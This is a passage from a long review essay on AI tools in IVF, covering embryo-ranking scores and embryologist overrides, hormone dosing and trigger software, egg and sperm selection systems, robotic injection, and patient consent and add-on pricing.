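Calculations from past readings cannot show how arbiters will respond to an AI's opinion. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 22 readers therefore arbitrated real cases. One human reader with AI and arbitration was noninferior to the usual system in both finding cancers and clearing healthy women. The arbiters corrected many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it for some women whose cancer was found later. By the end, 15 of the 21 readers who answered a survey said they only "somewhat trusted" the AI.

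The arbiters therefore removed some of the AI's mistakes and some of its correct findings. A second embryologist could do the same, but the laboratory would find it harder to learn which had happened.

The savings in breast screening also depend on removing a human reader. If one embryologist normally makes the choice, adding software and a colleague to settle disagreements creates extra work. To justify it, the clinic would have to show that it leads to better choices, and there is no evidence yet that it does.

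### Ties and clear cases

A laboratory could use the software only to break ties. In ROVER, only 5.7% of panels had embryos with identical grades, and the software's advantage in those panels, even if it was not due to chance, would add just 0.4 percentage points to the overall pregnancy rate. But embryologists would rarely need to look at the scores, and would not have to give up a preference to follow them. The main risk is that embryologists would declare ties sooner if they knew the software could settle them.

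Another design gives the software more authority by letting it decide the clear cases and pass the rest to a person. In learned deferral, researchers train a model to recognize which cases it should hand over. For each case, the model estimates the human's chance of being right, h(x), and the AI's chance, a(x). If c is the cost of the human's time in the same units, the case goes to the human when:

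h(x) − c > a(x)

Everett and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Wilder and colleagues that applied this idea to detecting breast cancer in lymph node tissue. Wilder's team trained a model to be most accurate where pathologists were weakest and to learn when to defer to them.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) provides some support for letting the AI decide clear cases without human review. In its online fact-checking experiment, participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight and made less effort when the AI was confident. A human check on a confident prediction may therefore add little.

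*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* tested a related system in which AI helped filter out normal mammograms, in a simulation, and gave an extra reading during actual screening to look for missed cancers. The system raised the detection rate by 10.4%, or one more cancer per 1,000 women, without recalling more women for tests. Arbiters had already considered four of the 11 additional cancers during routine screening. The number of human readings would fall by 31% if one arbiter settled each disputed case, 25% if two did and 19% if three did.

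Embryo ranking has fewer clear cases than mammogram screening. Most mammograms are normal, and software can identify many of them with little risk. An embryo with a very high score still has a substantial chance of failing, and a low score does not rule out pregnancy. EMJ's *AI in Embryology Expanding Beyond Embryo Selection* (2026) reports that, at one clinic, embryos with good grades but low AI scores led to pregnancy 42.8% of the time, close to the clinic's overall rate of 46%. Software that rejected those embryos without human review would have removed many viable ones.

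Learned deferral also requires data on who was right in past disagreements. Clinics rarely have this for one patient's embryos, so developers would have to train the model on artificial sets like ROVER's. If the software made the final choice in clear cases, it would no longer be adjunctive in the FDA's sense.

### What a clinic should record

A clinic could learn a lot about its own oversight by recording each patient's outcome along with the embryologist's first choice, the software's version and scores, the final choice and the reason for it. The embryologist should enter the first choice before seeing the scores, and the version should be recorded because updates can change the scores.

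The embryologist's first choice is the most important entry. It lets a clinic calculate how often its embryologists disagree with the software and how often they then switch to its choice, which the published LOTUS figures do not show. The clinic can also compare individuals. If one embryologist switches in 90% of disagreements and another in 10%, at least one of them is probably not judging the cases on their merits.

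First choices can also reveal a malfunction. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers monitor AI systems, since a doctor treating individual patients may not notice that a system is getting worse. Suppose embryologists in one laboratory normally disagree with the software for 34% of patients, but then disagree for 27 of 50 patients (54%). An increase this large would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so the laboratory should check whether a camera setting or the software has changed. If the log contained only final choices, the laboratory could miss the problem because some embryologists might have changed their choices to follow the faulty scores.

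Embryologists can choose their reason for an override from a short list, such as an abnormal division on video, a poor image, damage after thawing or a preference based on appearance. This would let the clinic separate overrides based on information the software lacked from those based on the same image the software used. Embryologists should also give a reason when they switch to the software's choice. If they can rarely name something they noticed on a second look, they are probably deferring to the software.

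Outcomes should include later transfers, because these give some information about a′. If the first transfer fails and the patient returns, the doctor may transfer the embryo that was passed over in the original disagreement. The clinic could compare the results of the software's picks, transferred after the embryologist's had failed, with those of the embryologist's picks, transferred after the software's had failed. The comparison would not be entirely fair, since staff decide when to override and some patients never return, but it would use evidence that most clinics already have.

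A single clinic would need years to learn much about its overrides from pregnancy outcomes. If it treated 1,000 patients a year who had more than one embryo to choose from, and overrode the software as often as in LOTUS, it would record about 190 overrides a year. Even a randomized comparison would need almost 700, so clinics would do better to pool their logs.

They would also have to agree on what counts as success. Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards: people with AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people without it. Their participants missed the first standard when the AI was reliable, reaching 81% accuracy against the AI's 90%, and missed the second when it became unreliable. For a clinic whose software is about as good as its embryologists, the second standard is the minimum, because a review that leaves patients worse off than unaided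 grading does not protect them. The clinic would have to meet the first, harder standard to show that letting embryologists override the score works better than simply following it.

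## Advice on hormone doses, eggs, sperm and robotic procedures

An embryologist who doubts an AI embryo score can usually look again before anything happens to the embryo. Some other uses of AI in an IVF cycle leave a person far less time to object or far less to examine. At some steps, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. At others, they can only stop a machine that is already working, or audit the results afterward, when it is too late to help that patient.

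### Hormone doses and the trigger injection

During stimulation, the doctor decides how much follicle-stimulating hormone to prescribe and when the patient should take the trigger injection. This injection makes the eggs finish maturing, and the doctor collects them about a day and a half later. If a hormone dose is too low, the doctor can raise it at the next visit, but can't undo a trigger injection. Giving the injection too early or too late means fewer mature eggs. But the doctor usually has a few hours to consider either decision, and can see the scans and blood tests that the software used.

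Letterie and Mac Donald described an early system for the daily decisions in ovarian stimulation in 2020. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Assisted Reproductive Technology* explains that such systems predict whether the doctor should stop or continue the stimulation. If the doctor should stop, they predict whether to trigger ovulation or cancel the cycle, and if not, when the patient should come back. Researchers compared the predictions with doctors' own decisions, so even a perfect score would show only that the software matched the doctors.

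Some newer tools predict how many mature eggs each option would produce. One is Stim Assist, from Alife, the company behind Embryo Predict. *Optimizing oocyte yield utilizing a machine learning model* (Canon, Leibner and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. For the starting dose, the software searches more than 20,000 past cycles for the 100 patients most similar in age, body mass index, number of small follicles and level of anti-Müllerian hormone (AMH), a blood marker of how many eggs remain. It then fits a curve to those patients' doses and egg numbers.

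For the trigger, it sorts the patient's follicles into six groups by size and adds her level of estradiol, a hormone that growing follicles produce. In outline:

predicted mature eggs = a + b₁n₁ + b₂n₂ + … + b₆n₆ + c × estradiol

Each n is the number of follicles in one size group, and the other letters are weights learned from past cycles. The tool makes separate predictions for triggering today, tomorrow and in two days. In one example, it predicts 6.0, 7.4 and 8.1 eggs, which is a reason to wait. A doctor can check these predictions much more easily than an embryo score, because they depend on measurements the doctor would use anyway. If the doctor knows that one large "follicle" on the scan is really a cyst, they know the prediction is too high.

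The measurements may themselves come from AI. *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* describes FOLLISCAN, which measures follicles on ultrasound scans, and suggests that by 2031 staff could be verifying automated counts instead of measuring each follicle. In a test on 5,508 scans, 98.2% of the larger follicles it marked were real. Its F1 score, which combines that figure with the share of real follicles it found, was 93.3%, which implies that it missed about one in nine. A doctor who checks a prediction only against FOLLISCAN's count will not notice the missed follicles.

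### Whether the dosing advice helps

Canon and colleagues compared 291 patients whose doctors used Stim Assist with similar patients whom the same doctors had treated earlier without it. Patients averaged 12.2 mature eggs with the tool and 11.2 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Bixby and Miller (2025), in *Real-world use of an artificial intelligence–powered clinical decision support tool*, found no difference in the number of mature eggs at another American clinic, but the total hormone dose was about 10% lower with Stim Assist, which would save patients money. However, the comparison patients were treated between 2019 and 2022, and the doctors may have changed their habits since then for other reasons.

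The doctors in Canon's study disagreed with 32.4% of the software's dose predictions and 17.0% of its trigger predictions. Patients whose doctors disagreed at least once had 0.8 more mature eggs than the matched earlier patients, and those whose doctors never disagreed had 1.0 more, so disagreeing seems to have reduced the number of mature eggs little, if at all. The software may also have had little effect, since the proportion of patients who took the trigger when the software's predictions favored it rose by only about 3.2%.

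EMJ's *How AI is Revolutionising Reproductive Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a much larger benefit from a conference study of another trigger algorithm. Doctors collected 12.3 eggs on average when their timing matched the algorithm's advice and 8.7 when it did not. EMJ treats this as evidence that the advice helps, but the comparison has the same flaw as the one between embryologists who agreed and disagreed with iDAScore. A patient with many follicles growing at the same pace may have both an obvious trigger day and plenty of eggs. In Canon's study, the raw numbers showed the opposite pattern, with 12.6 mature eggs in the cycles with a disagreement and 11.0 in the rest.

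A randomized trial provides better evidence that such advice can work. In *A multicenter randomized clinical trial with a novel decision support tool*, Diwekar, Bhoi and colleagues (2025) assigned 402 women to conventional treatment or to treatment with Opt-IVF, a tool that guided the doses, the trigger day and the day for starting the drug that prevents early ovulation. Women in the Opt-IVF group needed less hormone and had more mature eggs, more good-quality blastocysts and more pregnancies. *Implementation readiness* overlooks this trial when it says that AI dosing rests only on retrospective evidence.

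The newest results are less encouraging. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world implementation of AI-assisted starting gonadotropin dosing in routine ovarian stimulation*, studied a tool called POvaStim at a hospital in Beijing. They matched 119 women whose doctors used it to choose the starting dose with 119 whose doctors did not. With the tool, 49.6% had a baby, compared with 50.4% without it, but the margin of error for the difference ran from 13.5 percentage points lower with the tool to 11.9 points higher. Different doctors treated the two groups, so the tool's effect cannot be separated from theirs.

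The study is more useful as an example of how a clinic can limit overrides. The hospital told doctors to round POvaStim's dose up to the next available dose of the drug, and gave them only limited freedom to depart from the result. They followed this rule exactly in 102 of the 119 cycles and went below the calculated dose in only seven. Under the hospital's conversion table, a calculated dose of 151 units became 162.5, 175 or 225 units, depending on the brand. For some patients, the rounding rule could affect the dose more than the doctor's opinion. According to *Ovarian intelligence*, the tool's first prediction of egg numbers depends about 90% on AMH, so the doctors could at least have understood most of the tool's calculation.

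Stim Assist can fairly be called advisory, since it gives predictions and the doctor chooses. The term fits POvaStim less well at this hospital, where the calculated dose was the default. It does not fit at all in a trial listed in Find Trial's *Doctor versus AI for timing the IVF egg maturation trigger*, where either a doctor or an algorithm chooses the trigger day for each of 180 patients. A larger trial, with 644 women, began in April 2026. It compares AI-guided monitoring and triggering with physician-led decisions, according to Tundra Space's *AI-TOP Study Artificial Intelligence for Trigger Optimization*.

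### Eggs that nobody will use for years

A woman who freezes her eggs has plenty of time to consider advice about them but very little information to check it against. Dirican cites a series of 6,362 women in which the chance of a birth depended closely on their age at freezing and how many eggs they stored. Egg-scoring software adds an estimate of each egg's quality, which could affect whether a woman goes through another cycle to collect more.

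Suppose a woman has 12 frozen eggs, each with a 6% chance of leading to a birth. If the eggs succeed or fail independently, her chance of at least one birth is 1 − 0.94¹², or 52%. If the software wrongly puts each egg's chance at 9%, it will calculate a 68% chance, and she and her doctor may agree that she can stop at 12 eggs. She would need about 18 for a 68% chance. They can't find the mistake without thawing the eggs and trying to use them, and by then she may be too old to collect eggs of the same quality.

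Nicholson reports two studies from ESHRE's 2026 congress that used egg-scoring software from the Canadian company Future Fertility. Kenji Ezoe, of Kato Ladies Clinic in Japan, tested the company's Magenta system on eggs that were immature at collection and matured later in the laboratory. These eggs do worse on average, so a clinic has to decide whether to use them. The higher-scoring eggs were more likely to fertilize and become blastocysts. A clinic could use the score to identify eggs worth trying that it would otherwise discard. Using it to discard eggs the clinic would otherwise try is riskier, as it is with embryos.

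The other tool, ROSE, divides donated eggs into lots for different recipients. Lais Vanzella of Future Fertility presented results for more than 18,000 eggs from 11 centers. ROSE's lots missed a set target for blastocysts less often than simulated random lots did. Under the strictest criteria, the risk of complete failure was 66.1% lower, so if nine in every 100 random lots failed, about three in every 100 of ROSE's would.

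ROSE achieves this by spreading the good eggs more evenly among recipients. If the same eggs are given out either way, the average number of blastocysts per recipient should not change. Fewer recipients would get none, and those who would have been lucky would get slightly fewer. That is probably a good trade, but an embryologist who approves one lot cannot tell from that lot alone whether a different division would have been better. Because the comparison was with random lots, it also doesn't show how much ROSE would improve on a careful embryologist.

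A safer arrangement is for people to go first and a machine to check for what they missed. *Automation in the gamete laboratory* (Paulson, 2026) describes a device that searched the fluid from 582 patients' follicles after experienced embryologists had already screened it for eggs. It found 583 more, of which 41.2% were mature, and 54.3% of the samples contained at least one. The machine can catch an embryologist's mistake while the patient can still benefit, and if it finds nothing, she still has all the eggs the embryologist found.

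### Choosing a sperm in seconds

To inject a sperm into an egg, the embryologist has to pick one from many that are moving. A program called SiD assesses them in real time by how they swim. The embryologist still approves the choice and can reject a selected sperm that seems abnormal. However, they cannot check the sperm the program passed over, because those have moved by the time anyone could compare them.

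Montjean, Godin Pagé and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Single-Sperm Selection Software (SiD) during ICSI*, randomly divided 646 eggs between sperm chosen by SiD and sperm chosen by an embryologist. Each patient's eggs went into both groups, so differences between patients should not distort the result. Outcomes were slightly better with SiD, but the difference could be due to chance. *Implementation readiness* describes a similar result in 102 couples, where 72.1% of fertilized eggs became blastocysts with AI selection and 67.4% without. It also cites a systematic review that found no randomized evidence of better clinical outcomes from any such system. Mina Alikani, an embryologist who has co-authored research on robotic injection, told Scientific American that AI tools for selecting eggs, embryos and sperm are promising, but that studies have not consistently shown that they improve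 outcomes.

The limits of approval are clearer with a system called STAR, which looks for sperm in samples from men who appear to have none. A camera films the sample as it flows through a small chip. When the software detects a sperm, the chip diverts that bit of fluid into a separate container. STAR's precision was 0.89, meaning that 89% of its detections were real sperm. An embryologist can find the false detections by looking in the container, but any sperm the software missed flow out with the rest of the sample, and precision does not measure how many there were.

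STAR does more than advise, because the software selects what the embryologist sees. This may still be worthwhile for the patient, since the alternative is a person searching the whole sample by eye, and STAR's first clinical use led to a pregnancy. A laboratory could check for missed sperm by searching some of the rejected fluid by hand.

### Robotic injection and automated laboratories

In a 2023 study described in Remembryo's *First births using automated ICSI robot reported*, a robot did most of the injection procedure, and two healthy babies were born. A later system automated more of the steps, and operators controlled it from about 3,700 kilometers away. According to Zurowska's *World’s First Live Birth Achieved Through Remotely Operated ICSI System*, the AI performed nearly half of the steps by itself and the operators did the rest. Staff beside the machine still had to set it up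 and deal with problems. Each egg took almost ten minutes, which left at least some time to step in.

Conceivable Life Sciences, the company behind the remote system, has since automated more of the laboratory work. Dirican describes its pilot with 11 patients in Guadalajara, Mexico, in 2024. Three linked machines prepared the sperm, found the eggs and removed the cells around them, then selected and injected the sperm. Embryologists processed some of the eggs by hand for comparison. The table shows the results of this pilot and the remote case.

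| | Remote case, machine | Remote case, by hand | Pilot, machines | Pilot, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs | 5 | 3 | 70 | 58 |
| Fertilized | 4 | 3 | 45 | 47 |
| Usable blastocysts | 2 | 2 | 19 | 28 |
| Births | 1 | – | 5 (12 transfers) | – |

Five births from 12 transfers show that the machines can produce healthy embryos. But only 27% of the eggs they handled became usable blastocysts, compared with 48% of those handled by hand. For a patient with ten eggs, that is roughly three embryos instead of five. A gap this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time if the eggs were independent, but they came from just 11 patients, so the result is less certain. *Implementation readiness* lists the pilot as having no control arm, and so omits this comparison, the pilot's most worrying result. The patients were also favorable cases, since eight used donor eggs and the study excluded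 men with severe sperm problems.

An embryologist supervising these machines can stop an injection if the needle is in the wrong place. But a supervisor could have watched all 70 injections in the pilot and seen nothing wrong, because the lower yield might have been visible only in a comparison across many eggs. Supervisors who rarely do injections themselves may also become worse at stepping in, much as the doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study may have lost skill.

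A machine that injects an egg does more than advise. Dirican expects embryologists in automated laboratories to handle setup, troubleshooting, exceptions and quality control. He also suggests a commercial reason why automation has gone further in the laboratory than in the doctor's work. Doctors prescribe the treatment and buy the technology, so companies have little reason to remove them, while some companies have a business model that removes the embryologist. Conceivable disputes this. Femtech Insider (2026) reports that the company's automated laboratory, AURA, is meant to work alongside embryologists, and co-founder Alejandro Chavez-Badiola told Live Science that a human will always be part of the process. This leaves open whether the human would approve each step or only watch.

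Conceivable is running a study of AURA with 150 participants at two sites, according to Decentrialz's *Automation of the In Vitro Fertilization Laboratory*. Syfrah lists the proportion of tasks that AURA completes without human intervention as one of the study's two main outcomes. This is a sensible engineering measure, but AURA's result gets worse when an embryologist steps in to save an egg. The study would be more informative about oversight if it also recorded what each intervention prevented and which problems the staff noticed too late.

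Auditing could work better for these machines than it does for embryo ranking. The laboratory can see the next day whether each egg has fertilized, and it can divide one patient's eggs between the machine and an embryologist. According to Femtech Insider, the company says it has processed more than 1,000 eggs in pilots. Comparing that many eggs with an equal number injected by hand would be enough to detect a difference of about five percentage points in fertilization rate, less than a third of the gap in the 2024 pilot. Software may also speed up the audit. Nicholson describes a system, developed with data from more than 70,000 embryos, that forecasts a laboratory's blastocyst and implantation rates while the embryos are still growing.

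Laboratories have already tested Gavi, a machine that partly automates freezing, in a randomized trial. Of the fertilized eggs frozen with Gavi, 94% survived, compared with 96.7% of those embryologists froze by hand. Dirican regards the two methods as clinically equivalent. Before clinics use end-to-end automation routinely, he wants a randomized trial at several centers, replication by groups independent of the developer and follow-up of the children. Clinics are adopting robots before all of this evidence is available. MedTech Spectrum's *Overture Life Introduces Robotic ICSI to Transform IVF Procedures* reports that a clinic in Seoul has begun using another company's injection robot, and Femtech Insider covers a partnership to bring AURA to the United States.

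## What patients are told and what they may decide

Patients can't supervise an injection robot or check a follicle count, but a clinic needs a patient's consent before it transfers her embryo, which makes her a third decision-maker along with the embryologist and the doctor. She usually knows much less than they do about which embryo is likely to implant, but more about what she wants from the treatment. An embryo score serves one goal, which its developers chose in advance.

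### What "best" means

The software ranks embryos by their chance of reaching the outcome its developers trained it to predict. For iDAScore this is a fetal heartbeat, so the "best" embryo is the one most likely to reach that point. Suppose one embryo has a 60% chance of a heartbeat, and 15% of such pregnancies then miscarry. Another has a 54% chance, and 6% miscarry. Either embryo gives about a 51% chance of a birth, but the overall chance of a miscarriage after a heartbeat is 9% with the first and 3% with the second. A woman who has already had several miscarriages might well choose the second, but software that ranks by heartbeat would put the first on top. iDAScore and Embryo Predict don't give a separate figure for miscarriage, and neither do morphological grades.

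Patients also differ in how much they value speed. One who hopes for two children may want the laboratory to keep every embryo with any chance of success, while another may want the shortest route to one birth. The patient who wants two children has more to lose if the clinic discards embryos because of a low score, a risk that *Novel embryo selection strategies* also mentions.

Embryo-ranking software estimates only the chance of a pregnancy, but in ethics the "best" embryo can mean the one expected to have the best life. The philosopher Julian Savulescu proposed a principle of "procreative beneficence" in 2001, under which parents should select that child from those they could have. *Mapping ethical, legal, and social implications (ELSI) of preimplantation genetic testing (PGT)* counts 95 articles on selecting "the best" children, almost a fifth of the literature it covers. A patient who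 hears that AI has found her best embryo could easily think the software has assessed more than her chance of pregnancy.

Some people want to choose more than that. In a survey reported by the Uehiro Oxford Institute, 61% of participants were open to testing embryos for non-medical traits. However, the questions were about avoiding low IQ and antisocial behavior, and the researchers think this wording may have raised the figure.

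### The objections of Afnan and colleagues

Savulescu also co-wrote the best-known ethical critique of embryo scores, *Interpretable, not black-box, artificial intelligence should be used for embryo selection* (Afnan, Liu and colleagues, 2021). Its first objection is that an opaque score displaces shared decision-making, in which a doctor explains the options and the patient weighs them. If the only reason for choosing an embryo is its score of 8.9, the patient has nothing to weigh and can only accept or refuse the ranking. This is a return to a more paternalistic kind of medicine.

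Another worry is that software may select for traits without anyone knowing. These could include the baby's sex, or a disease trait that happens to be associated with a higher chance of implantation.

Their third objection was that nobody had published a trial of clinical effectiveness. They wanted randomized trials before clinics used the software. They also wanted follow-up of the children, and public data and code so that other researchers could check the models.

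Researchers have run trials since critics objected to the lack of them, but none has shown that an AI embryo score raises the pregnancy rate. Patients seldom got much explanation before AI either, which weakens the objection about shared decisions. An embryologist might say, "We chose the 4AA over the 4AB," and most patients can't judge whether that is a good reason. But they can ask what the letters mean and how much the difference matters, and the embryologist can answer.

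Koplin, Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Ethics of artificial intelligence in embryo assessment*, reject the idea that scoring an embryo dehumanizes anyone, because the software makes no judgment about the patient, and embryologists also judge embryos by how they look. They note that people often explain their own decisions only after the fact, so demanding full reasons only from software may be a double standard. They add that embryologists can be biased too, since their preferences depend on where and with whom they trained. They would still choose an interpretable model over an opaque one if it performed about as well.

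### A test with boys and girls

Sex ratios at birth are one way to check the worry about hidden traits. Figures from trials of AI ranking are hard to find, but there are plenty for embryos that embryologists chose by eye. *Factors affecting male-to-female ratio at birth in frozen-thawed embryo transfer cycles* takes its natural reference from Danish birth records, in which about 51.2% of babies are boys. In the study's own frozen transfers the share was 52.3%, and boys were more likely after blastocyst transfer. *Does the sex ratio of singleton births after frozen single blastocyst transfer* reports 55.1% boys, or 39 more per 1,000 births than the Danish figure.

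Koplin and colleagues are therefore right that a skewed sex ratio can arise without AI. The second study found a link between the baby's sex and the letter grade for the trophectoderm, but not the letter grade for the inner cell mass or the expansion number. *Blastocyst quality and perinatal outcomes of frozen-thawed single blastocyst transfer cycles* also cites research in which blastocysts with an A-grade trophectoderm were much more likely to be male than female. An embryologist who prefers an A for the trophectoderm may unintentionally choose slightly more male embryos.

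But grading may not be the main cause. *The Effect of Assisted Reproductive Technologies on Human Sex Ratios* reports a male skew among all blastocysts, which disappeared when the researchers counted only euploid ones. The sex ratio among transferred blastocysts did not differ from the ratio at birth. If more male embryos reach the blastocyst stage, a laboratory that chose blastocysts at random would still produce more boys. *Diameter of Human Day Five Blastocysts and Birth Sex* reports that studies conflict on whether male embryos also develop faster.

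These studies give Afnan's group some support, because researchers could trace the association to one letter of the Gardner grade, which they could not have done with a single opaque score.

Pregnancy trials are too small to settle whether AI makes the skew toward male births better or worse. Detecting a rise from 51.2% to 55.1% male would take about 2,600 births in each group, and the AI group of the iDAScore trial had about 210. A developer could get an answer much sooner from embryos that have been through PGT-A, a chromosome test that can also show an embryo's sex. The developer could take 1,000 pairs of euploid embryos, each pair a male and a female from the same patient, and count how often the software ranks the male one higher. If sex had no effect on the ranking, a result as lopsided as 540 to 460 would occur only about 1% of the time.

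This check works on a black box as well as on a transparent model, so the risk of sex bias is mainly a reason to test the software. But researchers can only test for traits they have thought of. And if male embryos did implant more often, accurate software would score them higher, and somebody would still have to decide whether an even sex ratio was worth a slightly lower pregnancy rate.

### Telling patients, and letting them refuse

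Koplin and colleagues conclude that their concerns do not amount to arguments against using AI, but that patients may be owed a say in it. They first give the case for not telling patients about the AI. Patients have already agreed to embryo selection, AI may not change its nature or risks, and clinics don't report every conversation between colleagues that influenced a choice. They say this case is most persuasive if an embryologist still makes the final decision.

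Against this, they argue that some patients who object to AI would not object to advice from a doctor's colleague. Clinics should respect the objection whether or not it is well-founded, just as doctors respect a competent Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a blood transfusion. In Dawn's *AI tools help choose best embryos for in vitro fertilisation* (2025), Koplin says patients should know about the AI and "should ideally be able to opt out".

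The evidence on how embryologists use scores strengthens his case. The argument for not telling patients about the software assumes that the embryologist really makes the decision. But in Kim's test, junior embryologists switched to the software's choice in more than half of the cases where they had disagreed with it, which makes its score hard to compare to a passing remark from a colleague.

An opt-out also requires somebody in the laboratory who can still grade embryos without the software. Koplin and colleagues ask whether clinics have a moral duty to keep that option, and they worry about embryologists losing the skill. If a laboratory has handed all its grading to software, as ASRM suggests laboratories might, a patient who refuses AI may have to go elsewhere. The same group, at Monash University in Australia, published 11 recommendations for Australian clinics in *Recommendations for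 the ethical implementation of machine learning tools for embryo assessment* (Johnston, Koplin and colleagues, 2024). Ferring Pharmaceuticals, which sells fertility drugs, partly funded the project, according to Monash University's *Ethical Implementation of Machine Learning Tools for Embryo Assessment*.

Disclosure is useful only if it tells patients how much the software improves on the embryologist's own choice. Dawn quotes Frida Entezami of the American Hospital of Paris, which was testing software from the Israeli company AIVF. She says the embryo the software recommends will have a 70% probability of being free of genetic abnormalities, and calls this a significant improvement because about half of embryos have them. But without the software, the patient would have received the embryologist's first choice, which is probably better than an average embryo. The benefit to the patient is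 the difference between 70% and the probability for that first choice, which the article does not give.

### What patients say they want

In surveys, patients accept AI as an assistant but not as the decision-maker. UCD's *Patient perceptions on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in fertility treatment* (2025) summarizes 206 responses from fertility patients in Ireland, collected between June and December 2024. Of these, 74% were comfortable with AI assisting an embryologist, but 93.1% were not comfortable with AI alone selecting the embryo. Around 90% felt the same about AI alone choosing sperm or analyzing semen. Men were more likely than women to accept AI acting alone. When asked whether AI could improve outcomes, 56% did not know.

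*Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* describes a survey of 200 fertility patients by Cromack and colleagues, in which 55% supported AI in medicine generally and 46% trusted reproductive care informed by it. Patients wanted to know why a system had ranked one embryo above another, and whether the ranking used their own history or only population averages. An opaque score does not show why an embryo ranked higher, and iDAScore does not use the patient's history.

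The wider public seems more relaxed, but about asking AI for advice, which is very different from letting software choose an embryo. MadeForMums' *More than half of Brits would use AI for fertility advice* reports a poll of 2,000 UK adults, commissioned by the clinic group TFP Fertility, in which 57% said they would consider asking AI for fertility advice.

The Irish survey asked about AI assisting and AI alone, but much real use falls between the two. In LOTUS, staff transferred the software's first choice for 81% of patients in the AI group and could override it for any of them. It is unclear whether the 74% who accept an assistant would also accept software whose choice stands unless someone objects. A clinic would not learn this from a consent form that says only "AI assists our embryologists." A better form would state whether the embryologist chooses an embryo before seeing the software's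 score, and how often the clinic transfers an embryo other than the software's first choice.

### When the embryologist and the software disagree

Patients rarely hear about disagreements between embryologists, although these are common. Alife Health (2026) cites research in which specialists disagreed about the top embryo 34.6% of the time, or 44% when there were at least three embryos. In the randomized trial, the embryologist's assessment differed from iDAScore's for 34% of patients. On those figures, embryologists disagree with software about as often as with each other, so it would be odd to tell patients about every disagreement with the software but none between embryologists.

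Telling everyone would also distress some patients whose transfers fail. If disputed transfers fail about as often as others, roughly 18% of patients would have a failed transfer and know that the embryologist and the software had disagreed about which embryo to use. Many would wonder whether the other embryo would have worked, and nobody could tell them.

Telling a patient that the AI and the embryologist disagree is most useful when she has something to contribute to the choice. If the two embryos are rated similarly, her view could reasonably settle the matter when she can afford only one transfer, has a history of miscarriage, or wants to keep a particular embryo for later. The clinic should then tell her which embryo the AI and the embryologist each prefer, the embryologist's reason, and that the other embryo will stay frozen. Clinics could ask patients before treatment whether they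 want to hear about such disagreements.

*Artificial Intelligence in Routine IVF Practice* warns that patients may feel pressure to accept AI rankings of embryos without understanding their limitations. An opt-out protects a patient who wants the embryologist to choose, because she is only refusing a tool. A patient who insists on the software's choice is asking for more, since patients can generally refuse a treatment but can't require a doctor to provide one the doctor thinks is wrong.

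If the clinic follows the US labels for embryo-ranking software, the software's first choice should never be an embryo the laboratory considers unfit. When a patient asks for the software's first choice, the clinic would have good grounds to refuse if the embryo had thawed badly or the video showed an abnormal division. Refusing is harder to justify if the embryologist simply prefers the look of another embryo. In the 1,681 pairs from the EMBRYOAID comparison, the model was right in 57% of the disagreements, so on that evidence a patient would not be foolish to side with the software.

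### Paying for the score

British patients often pay extra for optional treatments of unproven benefit, which the regulator, the HFEA, calls treatment add-ons. Its *Time-lapse imaging and incubation* gives time-lapse imaging a black rating for improving the chance of having a baby, whether an embryologist or software analyzes the images. Black is the second-worst of five ratings and means that moderate- or high-quality evidence shows no effect on the outcome. The worst, red, is for add-ons that may be unsafe or make treatment less effective.

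The "no effect" rating is too definite for AI. Most of the studies listed for it date from 2012 to 2022, before the iDAScore trial, which could not rule out a moderate loss or a small gain. But a patient deciding whether to pay needs evidence of a benefit, and there is none. The rating also covers only software used with a time-lapse incubator. Embryo Predict, which Alife sells in the UK, can score a single picture from an ordinary microscope, so the rating does not clearly apply to it.

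The HFEA doesn't set prices. It reports a 2023 agreement with professional and patient bodies that clinics should offer treatments that lack strong evidence only as research, and should not charge patients extra to take part. In The Independent's *Costly add-on offered by IVF clinics ‘does not increase odds’*, Tim Child, who chairs the HFEA's scientific committee, says patients are often willing to do everything they can to improve their chances.

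*A paradigm shift in fertility care?* (Van Blarikom and Perrotta, 2026) compares how clinic websites, newspapers and professional publications discuss AI in British and Dutch IVF. According to the summary by King's Global Affairs at King's College London, Dutch basic insurance covers the first three IVF cycles per ongoing pregnancy. Insured care must be proven effective, so clinics may not charge patients for unproven add-ons. In the UK, patients paid privately for about three-quarters of cycles in 2023, and prices are unregulated.

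One British group charges £995 a cycle for its own AI tool, based on retrospective studies by its staff that show only a marginal gain. If the tool raised the pregnancy rate by 5 percentage points, the benefit that the iDAScore trial's planners hoped for but did not find, patients would pay a total of £19,900 for each additional pregnancy. That would buy almost four cycles at the HFEA's average price of £5,000, or one and a half at the £12,000 that the summary quotes from another survey. The HFEA suggests that patients consider saving for more cycles instead of buying unproven add-ons.

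Most Dutch clinics are cautious about AI, and many tell patients about a large Dutch trial in which time-lapse selection did not raise pregnancy rates. The exceptions are a university center that funds its own research and clinics owned by an international network, which call the Dutch system too rigid. A clinic's ownership therefore seems to matter as well as its country. The comparison covers only statements made by clinics and in publications, so it can't show whether British embryologists rely on scores more than Dutch ones do.

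Most British clinic websites in the sample still displayed the HFEA's older, milder rating for time-lapse after the regulator had downgraded it, which shows that publishing ratings is not enough. Van Blarikom and Perrotta doubt that patients weigh evidence the way the regulator assumes, because they think hope and the fear of later regret matter more. They ask why patients should pay for time-lapse at all if its main benefit is to make the laboratory more efficient.

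Charging separately for AI does help with consent in one way, because a patient who sees the charge on her bill knows the clinic used AI. A clinic that includes the score in its standard price could use it on every embryo without telling patients. A ban on separate charges therefore makes a duty to disclose more important.

Embryologists may be more reluctant to override a score that the patient has paid for, though this appears to be untested. A patient who has paid £995 for AI selection may feel cheated if the embryologist sets the result aside, especially if the clinic's website promised that AI would find her best embryo. The embryologist can avoid an awkward explanation by following the score. A clinic could reduce this pressure by selling the service as a review by both the software and an embryologist, with no promise about whose choice prevails. A clinic that stopped charging but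 kept the same software could measure the effect of payment by comparing how often its embryologists overrode the score before and after the change.

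## Who is responsible when the advice or the override is wrong

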